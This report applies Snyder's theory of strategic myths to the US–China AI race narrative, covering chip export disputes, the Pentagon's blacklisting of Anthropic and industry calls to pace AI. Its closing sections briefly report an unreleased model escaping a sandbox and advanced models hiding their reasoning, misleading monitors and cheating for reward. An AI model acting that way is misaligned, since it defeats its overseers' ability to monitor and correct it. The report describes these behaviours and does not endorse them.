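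By 2025 politicians of both parties were calling for America to beat China in AI unprompted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which blames the arms-race framing for weak domestic regulation, quotes Biden saying in his farewell address that America, and not China, must lead the world in AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Once both parties accept this premise, a company only has to connect its own request to it, as Altman did when he testified at the hearing and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

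### The order that Trump postponed

An episode in May 2026 shows the argument in use. Trump had planned to sign an order on AI oversight on May 21. It would have let developers volunteer their most advanced models for testing by security agencies up to 90 days before release. The plan followed alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had called in Wall Street's chief executives in April to warn them about the model.

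Trump postponed the signing of an AI executive order hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), he then praised AI for "tremendous good" and "tremendous numbers of jobs".

People involved in the decision gave reporters other reasons. Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of its sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of Nextgov's sources said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

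*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) gives the fullest account of Sacks's part. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order, and earlier that week he had reportedly said he would not oppose the testing plan. Politico reported that he then told Trump the voluntary tests would work like a licensing system and delay new models, and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Neither objection depends on China. But Kahn adds that Sacks sees a potentially existential race with China and thinks regulation would make America lose it, so he may have equated delay with losing the race.

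China was therefore Trump's public reason, and probably one of several real ones. A strategic myth would work this way, by giving people with other motives a respectable public reason. But Trump could also have believed what he said about China and disliked regulation for its own sake.

The episode fits a logrolling coalition badly. Partners in a logroll would use their shared argument to defend one another's programmes, but the developers were split over an order that would have given security agencies more power. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured it, while the heads of Meta and xAI lobbied against it. Semafor reports that the opponents succeeded because they could appeal to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The intelligence agencies were also competing with the Commerce Department to run the tests.

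The opponents also won less than it first appeared, because Trump signed an order on June 2 after all. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. A CNBC reporter quoted in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) called it "slightly weaker" than expected. The opponents had gained a twelve-day delay and a shorter review. If the race argument could justify any sacrifice, it should have stopped the order entirely.

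### The match with Snyder's three families

Nobody in this debate has compared the race arguments in detail with Snyder's families of myth, so this report applies his scheme to them below.

Snyder's first family of myths holds that gains accumulate. Its counterpart in AI is the claim that whoever is first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses advocates' own writings to set out the steps they expect. AI systems learn to do AI research, so the leader improves faster than anyone else. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons, disarms its rivals with them and keeps its position indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic made a commercial version of the argument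 to investors, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

Like the British reasoning about Fashoda, this argument needs every step to hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four steps has a 70% chance of holding if the previous ones do. The chance that all four hold is then only 24%. But a 24% chance that a rival will dominate the world would be a very good reason to act, so the argument's fragility doesn't settle what to do.

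A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disputes the last step. It argues that Chinese developers follow American ones closely enough to build superintelligence soon after them, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. That monopoly lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. Believers in a decisive advantage can reply that a superintelligence could design better versions of itself, which a bomb can't do.

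Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument differs from Snyder's account of myths in an important way. Snyder's myths are claims about what expansion will achieve, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly disputes a claim about China. In his 2026 chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that actors linked to the United States are almost entirely responsible for constructing and promoting the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Yet in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely. So he accepts that a lasting advantage may be possible but denies that China is pursuing it. If he is right on both points, American leaders are mistaken about China, but the belief in cumulative gains may not be a myth. China's conduct needs a separate examination.

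The second family is the belief that the attacker has the advantage. Aschenbrenner expects the leader's military advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Others worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat such methods.

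But moving first in AI mostly means building it first, which is not an attack. Trying to deny China chips before it can catch up is closer to preventive war, but even that involves no force. The belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the world is most dangerous if both sides hold it. An American who persuades China of it gives China a reason to consider sabotage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over AI for now, since both have nuclear weapons and policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

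The third family includes the belief that threats work and the image of the enemy as a paper tiger, both deadly and weak. Aschenbrenner calls China "a formidable adversary", but he expects that once America is clearly winning, Chinese leaders will know that "their only option is to come to the table". Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) describes a strategy in which allied democracies develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and those that refused would face a superior military. Both writers expect threatened states to give way, but Snyder found that such states usually resist.

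Their picture of China is more consistent than the Japanese militarists' picture of America. A country can have excellent engineers and a huge industrial base and still lack advanced chips, so it makes sense to call China strong and think export controls could slow it. The Japanese relied on a guess about their enemy's will to fight. Aschenbrenner relies on a similar guess only at the end, when he expects Beijing to accept defeat, and he mentions the danger of "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. Rendall and colleagues think it could be very hard to reach that point without a preventive war and then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

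The serious essays also lack what Snyder called "no tradeoffs". Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to make AI safe. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote at length, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that fear of losing could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. They compare the result to "global Russian roulette". Schmidt had chaired the commission that called for more spending to counter China, and Wang had bought the advertisement about winning the AI war. Both still publicised the worst danger of the race, which people promoting a strategic myth do not usually do.

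Lobbyists leave out the drawbacks. In its submission, OpenAI gave beating China as a reason for everything it wanted. Trump described American AI as winning, beneficial and good for jobs, although Vice President JD Vance had acknowledged two days earlier that AI had "some downsides" and that the government was trying to balance safety against innovation. Snyder's description therefore fits the race narrative best in lobbying and speeches, and much less well in the essays that gave it intellectual credibility.

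### Threat inflation and sincere belief

Rendall and colleagues are among the few writers on AI who cite Snyder. They argue in one sentence that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and that this lobbying resembles earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a parochial interest exaggerated foreign threats. The parallel is partly reasonable, since developers know more than outsiders about what their models can do. But developers have no special knowledge of what the Chinese government intends, which is the part of the threat Ó hÉigeartaigh says they got wrong.

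The comparison also concerns exaggeration by an industry, which can happen without a second group trading support with it. Rendall and colleagues do not describe a logroll. They write that some promoters of the narrative probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat deliberately.

There is a good case that belief came first. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published three years before the Chinese plan, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how the first project to reach superintelligence might take over the world. Jason Matheny had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford before he worked at the commission that Schmidt chaired. According to Liu, WIRED traced the 2022 export controls to a small group of officials and researchers that included Matheny. Open Philanthropy funded two institutions that influenced the controls, the Center for Security and Emerging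 Technology and RAND, because it was concerned about global catastrophes. It had made a $30 million grant to OpenAI and had close personal ties to Anthropic, but it was giving money away and had no contract to win.

These people also imposed a policy that cost American chipmakers sales in China. That would be a strange first major result for a story that began as a way to make money for American technology firms. Alvin Graylin, a critic of the policy at the Asia Society, grants in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that it reflects "genuine strategic concerns". Those concerns had some basis, even if lobbyists raised them for selfish reasons. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model good enough to alarm Washington.

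Snyder traced strategic myths to the coalitions that profit from them, but this evidence suggests that the belief in a decisive advantage began elsewhere. The theory could still apply, because a company that wants fewer rules can pay to spread the helpful parts of an argument that honest people have already made. Belief then comes before propaganda, the reverse of blowback, but testing the theory by asking what advocates believe is just as hard.

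Some evidence could still separate belief from opportunism in particular cases, most importantly whether advocates follow the argument when it goes against their own interests. Zuckerberg used the argument against limits on facial recognition in 2018. Meta later funded an advocacy group that ran advertisements about the race and opposed state AI laws, and in August 2026 he was still calling for actions that would "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". On regulation, the argument has consistently favoured his company, which is suspicious, though a sincere believer in light regulation would have the same record. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the May order, which could have delayed their own products. This is some evidence of sincere belief, although established companies can sometimes bear such delays more easily than new rivals.

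Aschenbrenner's investments are evidence that he expects a boom in AI, but they are little evidence of whether he fears China. Soon after publishing his essay, he started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if governments and companies build what he recommended, but anyone who believed his forecast would want to buy the same shares.

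Private records would be better evidence of what advocates believe, especially if they showed people describing China one way to officials and another way to colleagues or investors. The closest public evidence is the intelligence official's verdict on Altman. Another test is how advocates respond to contrary evidence. Liu reports that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Someone who sincerely believed in a race to AGI should either revise that belief or explain why the plan is misleading, while an opportunist would probably redefine winning. By that standard, Washington's change of goal from reaching AGI first to exporting American technology looks suspicious, but the officials who made the change were new and had doubted that AGI was close.

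By September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Trump refused because of the competition with China, and he and his allies dismissed the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving. Altman had cited the same competition nine years earlier, when he told intelligence officials that his company needed billions to keep up with China.

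## Do the quarrels over chip exports and military use show that there is no coalition?

American companies and officials who agree that their country must beat China in AI spent much of 2025 and 2026 fighting one another. Two of these disputes are the strongest evidence against a coalition. Nvidia and its allies fought senior security officials over selling chips to China. The Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not drop its last two limits on how the armed forces could use its models.

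### Selling chips to China

The government has kept expanding its limits on chip sales to China "in fits and starts" since the first controls of October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

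Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed the controls for years. He argued that if China can buy less powerful American chips, it has less reason to develop its own and will stay dependent on the United States. David Sacks made the same argument inside the White House. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies like Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also opposed stricter controls, according to Transformer.

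Anthropic took the other side. Dario Amodei called for tighter controls and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, and its Chinese competitors want the same chips, so tighter controls would help its business as well as address its stated fear.

Companies were slow to ask openly for sales to China. When the White House invited proposals for the Action Plan in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). This silence looks more like caution than a deal in which chipmakers tolerated the controls in return for help elsewhere, because within months Huang was lobbying Trump in person to allow sales.

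Huang's lobbying concerned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

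Later that year Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is older than Nvidia's best chips but still powerful. In return, the chips would pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this as a deal between Huang and Trump that infuriated people who wanted to deprive Chinese developers of computing power.

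The government therefore received money for the licences, though not much by its standards. Sales started slowly, partly because Beijing let in few of the chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A 25% tariff on sales of that size would bring in about $600 million. There is no sign that the officials who opposed the sales received anything in return for accepting them.

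### The split inside the cabinet

In 2026 the dispute moved to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that American officials suspect of diverting advanced chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, Caputo and Curi (2026) report that Trump approved action against suspected smuggling in May, August and November, and that Lutnick's Commerce Department repeatedly failed to carry it out. Their account draws on six people who had heard or been briefed on the discussions.

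On November 5 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Pete Hegseth made the case to Trump for restrictions. Lutnick, the only one to object, warned that the restrictions would "start a trade war with China". Trump called Elon Musk, who favoured the restrictions, and then approved them.

These sources may have held a grudge. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, note that Bessent and Lutnick had been rivals since both sought the job of treasury secretary, and the Commerce Department denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick at all. But the split is on the public record. Bessent said that the Treasury, the State Department and the Pentagon had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's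 Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Then on November 15 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced a new rule. Its press release stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it (BIS, 2026).

The leaders of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau resisted strict rules, even though such rules give its officials more influence. Their position was the opposite of what the bureau's interest in power would predict. The department had not added any company to its main blacklist in more than a year. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The staff may have wanted stricter rules,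 but they took orders from political appointees, who had a trade truce with Beijing to protect. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

Nvidia's influence over the bureau may be another explanation. Curi and Caputo cite a New York Times report that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments said instead that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected its sites, and that Justice then took over the criminal case. If the newspaper is right, the episode is closer to regulatory capture than to logrolling.

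### Where the rules stand

The November rule closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Technopolis News reported a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the next year. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China.

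While his administration was imposing these limits, Trump was helping Huang, who had fought them, return to Nvidia. Huang had lost his job that month after scrutiny of his ties to a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Huang has said he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Trump told CNBC that he had "felt very strongly that he should come back".

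Bessent had led the push for restrictions, but on November 21 he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Many members of Congress wanted tighter restrictions. By December 9 the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export-control measures, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, and Congress was expected to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Senators had been seeking laws to track advanced chips and to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on chipmaking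 machines. In early December the government still allowed H200 sales case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies had lobbied the White House in September to remove or soften the bill's limits on chip sales. The same approach had worked for Nvidia in 2025, when Congress left out the GAIN AI Act. This time a scandal hurt the company. The Business Times reports that members of both parties backed the measures after senators questioned Huang about whether Nvidia had complied with export law.

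| | For tighter limits or stricter enforcement | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic | Nvidia, AMD, the council representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft |
| Cabinet in 2026 | Treasury, State, the Pentagon, the trade representative | Commerce |
| Advisers and former officials | Musk, officials from Trump's first term | Sacks |
| Congress in December 2026 | Many members of both parties | Fewer members, after the hearing |

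Trump doesn't fit in either column. He approved the H20 and H200 sales, approved action against smuggling three times, and then backed Huang's return.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over military use began in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers and, according to *US AI arms race* (2026), had cut its restrictions from 25 pages to two. But it would not supply the military without assurances that its models would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

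A later court opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), describes how the dispute unfolded. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude, Anthropic's model, in the department's systems created a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Officials more typically give this label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

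In mid-July the Air Force extended the purge to its suppliers. It wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month they learned that they could ignore the order for now, according to the New York Times report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The order could still return, depending on the outcome of Anthropic's lawsuits.

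Although the Pentagon's leaders had declared Anthropic a danger to national security, the National Security Agency, part of the defence department, had kept using the company's Mythos model and treated it as essential. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos they would find it far harder to detect and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting it off would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

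The courts divided too. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not use a contract dispute to punish Anthropic more widely, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). She blocked the government from ordering other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and from telling contractors they could not do unrelated business with it. On September 25, in a separate case, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude was a security risk.

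Officials also disagreed about Anthropic. In early September Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, reaffirmed the blacklist a day after Lutnick's remarks cast doubt on it, as Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Four days after the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, Amodei was at the White House to sign the accord on superintelligence.

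### Three readings of the division

The simplest reading is that there is no coalition. Each group pursues its own aims and works with others when that suits it, while policy depends largely on who last persuaded Trump. The best evidence is that Anthropic and Hegseth apparently never made a trade that would have been easy. Anthropic had long wanted tighter chip controls, and Hegseth wanted unrestricted models, which Anthropic could supply. Each could have offered the other support on chips in return for concessions on military use. But Hegseth argued in front of the president for stricter chip enforcement, including restrictions on suspected smugglers, while his department was excluding Anthropic. The two agreed about chips for their own reasons, and neither gained anything from it in their dispute over military use.

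There may instead be two competing coalitions, one that wants to deny China technology and another that wants to sell American technology everywhere. Transformer describes two such networks. One, which includes Eric Schmidt, Anthropic, and the research institutes that Open Philanthropy funded, influenced policy under Biden. The other, which includes investors and companies close to Sacks, Andreessen Horowitz and Peter Thiel, gained influence under Trump. Phenomenal World similarly finds a split between national security experts, whom it considers true believers in a struggle against Chinese authoritarianism, and Silicon Valley executives looking for markets.

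This reading explains the chip dispute well, but "coalition" may be too strong a word for either side. Anthropic and the Pentagon took the same side on chips while they were fighting each other in court. Bessent led the fight for stricter rules, then declared the matter closed before Congress did. Musk had joined Sacks in fighting the May order on AI oversight, but he supported restrictions on suspected chip smuggling that the sellers opposed. Each side's members seem to share an aim, but there is little evidence that they trade support to achieve it.

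Rivalry between the two sides would not necessarily produce restraint. Denying China chips and spreading American technology abroad are both expansionist AI policies, so policy would be expansionist whichever side won. The two sides disagree about how the United States should gain power over China, but neither argues that it should stop trying.

The last reading is that one loose coalition exists, and its policy is contradictory because it combines incompatible demands. Phenomenal World comes closest to this view, describing a "fissiparous bloc of national security and Big Tech" that has to smooth over the conflicts between defence and profit. Its essay also applies an idea from John Hobson, the critic of imperialism to whom Legro and Moravcsik trace Snyder's theory. Hobson thought that empires gave industrialists and financiers somewhere to invest surplus capital, and the essay argues that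 exporting American AI systems now does the same for technology companies.

The H200 deal can be made to fit this reading. Nvidia could sell older chips, opponents of the sales kept the ban on newer ones, and the government collected a tariff. The November rule also gave both sides something by restricting sales to five countries but sparing American-owned companies there. But a president would make such compromises to quiet two angry groups whether or not they had a bargain with each other. Critics such as Scissors and Wong (2026) see the policy as inconsistent. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, they argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit.

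### What conflict would count against Snyder

In Snyder's theory, partners in a logrolling coalition can resent one another and compete for money, but each lets the others' programmes go ahead, so the coalition pursues all of them. The Junkers disliked the German fleet but voted for it, and the contradiction appeared abroad, where each programme antagonised another power. Because the theory predicts this particular kind of contradiction, evidence can count against it. That would be impossible if agreement and any kind of conflict were both taken as proof of a coalition.

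Conflict therefore counts against the theory when groups use their influence to stop one another's main programmes, when the losers get nothing in return, and when policy reverses each time a different group wins over the president. Secret compensation is always possible, but anyone who claims it happened needs evidence.

The chip dispute mostly shows this pattern. Nvidia worked to defeat the GAIN AI Act and the measures that followed it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a rule that could cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars, and there is no sign that they offered the company anything in return. Trump helped Huang return to his job, but that did not restore Nvidia's sales. The government reversed its policy on the H20 within three months. A logroll would also have been difficult to arrange, because the government can't both allow the sale of a chip to China and withhold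 it. The two sides could have traded only by bringing in another issue that mattered less to one of them, as the voters did in Riker and Brams's example, and nobody has reported such a deal.

Despite the reversals, the controls have become much broader since 2022, and the government has also promoted American AI exports to friendly countries. This fits a coalition better, since Snyder would expect both programmes to grow. On this view, the quarrels are mainly about the boundary between the programmes, particularly over older chips and data centres in Southeast Asia. But both programmes would also have grown if two camps had each won some disputes without a bargain, so their growth is not enough to show that there was one.

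The Anthropic dispute is weaker evidence against a coalition in one respect, because the two sides were arguing over terms and Anthropic was willing to sell to the military. The military also had other suppliers, and a coalition can survive the loss of one member if others can supply the same thing. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release.

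In another respect the dispute is stronger evidence against a logrolling coalition. In Judge Lin's account, the government linked separate issues by threatening penalties rather than offering favours, so a company that refused one customer's terms could lose unrelated business. That shows the Pentagon trying to force a supplier to obey. Anthropic was not strong enough to demand favours and had to go to court to keep its other customers. The NSA kept using Mythos because it needed the model, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power but no political ally against Hegseth.

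A single coalition that includes both Nvidia and the officials trying to limit its sales is therefore the least convincing of the three readings. The chip dispute fits best with two loose camps competing for Trump's support, while the Anthropic dispute looks like a customer and a supplier fighting over a contract. A narrower coalition could still exist around issues outside both disputes, such as faster permits for data centres and larger military budgets for AI, but showing this would require evidence that the groups traded support for those measures.

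## Has the race policy gone further than its backers want?

In Snyder's theory, the partners can end up with a larger policy than any of them wanted, and it can hurt them all, as in the invented example where three programmes provoked a rival. If this has happened with AI, groups that once called for American dominance should now be asking for less. OpenAI, at least, has changed its tone. In March 2025 it cited China in support of everything it wanted from the Action Plan. By September 2026 it wanted somebody to slow the whole industry down, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

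### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

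They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores too and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that perplexity could serve as a limit by itself. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A company that had reached such a limit could keep improving its models through more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and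 receives rewards for success.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

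Dario Amodei had asked for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping more and more to build its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, outlines a law that includes limits on how fast AI improves itself.

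Neither company wants to stop developing AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls. Both companies now think that developers, themselves included, are improving their models too fast, but no government programme sets that speed. Their statements therefore support Snyder only if the policy includes the companies' own haste. The statements give little sign that either company wants fewer data centres, weaker chip controls or a smaller military budget for AI.

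### What the companies gave up

A company can call for restraint without giving anything up if it expects nobody to agree. Its actions are better evidence of what it wants, particularly when it gives up money or time to take them.

OpenAI did pause some work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that the company had halted its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Altman and Brockman, who date a pause to September, wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for its new model was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training can free chips for paying customers, so the pause may have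 set OpenAI back less than it seemed.

OpenAI made a small sacrifice by publishing the perplexity scores. Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Investors apparently did not think the delay would hurt the company much, though they may also have hoped that a law would soon slow its competitors.

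Self-interest could explain the appeals from either company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown can help a leading company keep its lead or give a trailing company time to catch up. Altman also had a commercial reason for caution. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports him saying that the shift towards safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in American companies.

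These motives don't show that the companies are insincere. Six weeks is a real delay in an industry where a lead can last only months. But the companies have shown only that they will accept modest delays alone. They say they would accept larger ones if they all delayed together, but they haven't shown this.

### Staff and security officials

Employees asked for a way to slow down before their bosses did. In July 2026, 1,134 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

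By November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills's sources also blamed reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat for its reward. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore make the problem worse by pushing companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

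OpenAI answered Mills by pointing to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

The employees' statements are somewhat better evidence of preference than their employers' statements. Staff who own shares stand to lose money if a company holds back its best product, and anonymous sources gain no publicity. Resigning means giving up even more, and one of Anthropic's leading researchers resigned shortly before the September appeals, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. But worried employees are also the most likely to talk to a reporter, so two dozen sources can't show what most staff think.

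The employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Snyder treats each partner in a coalition as having one interest, but a developer has no single interest if its researchers want to stop and its shareholders want to sell. The policy can then go further than much of the developer's workforce wants and still suit its owners.

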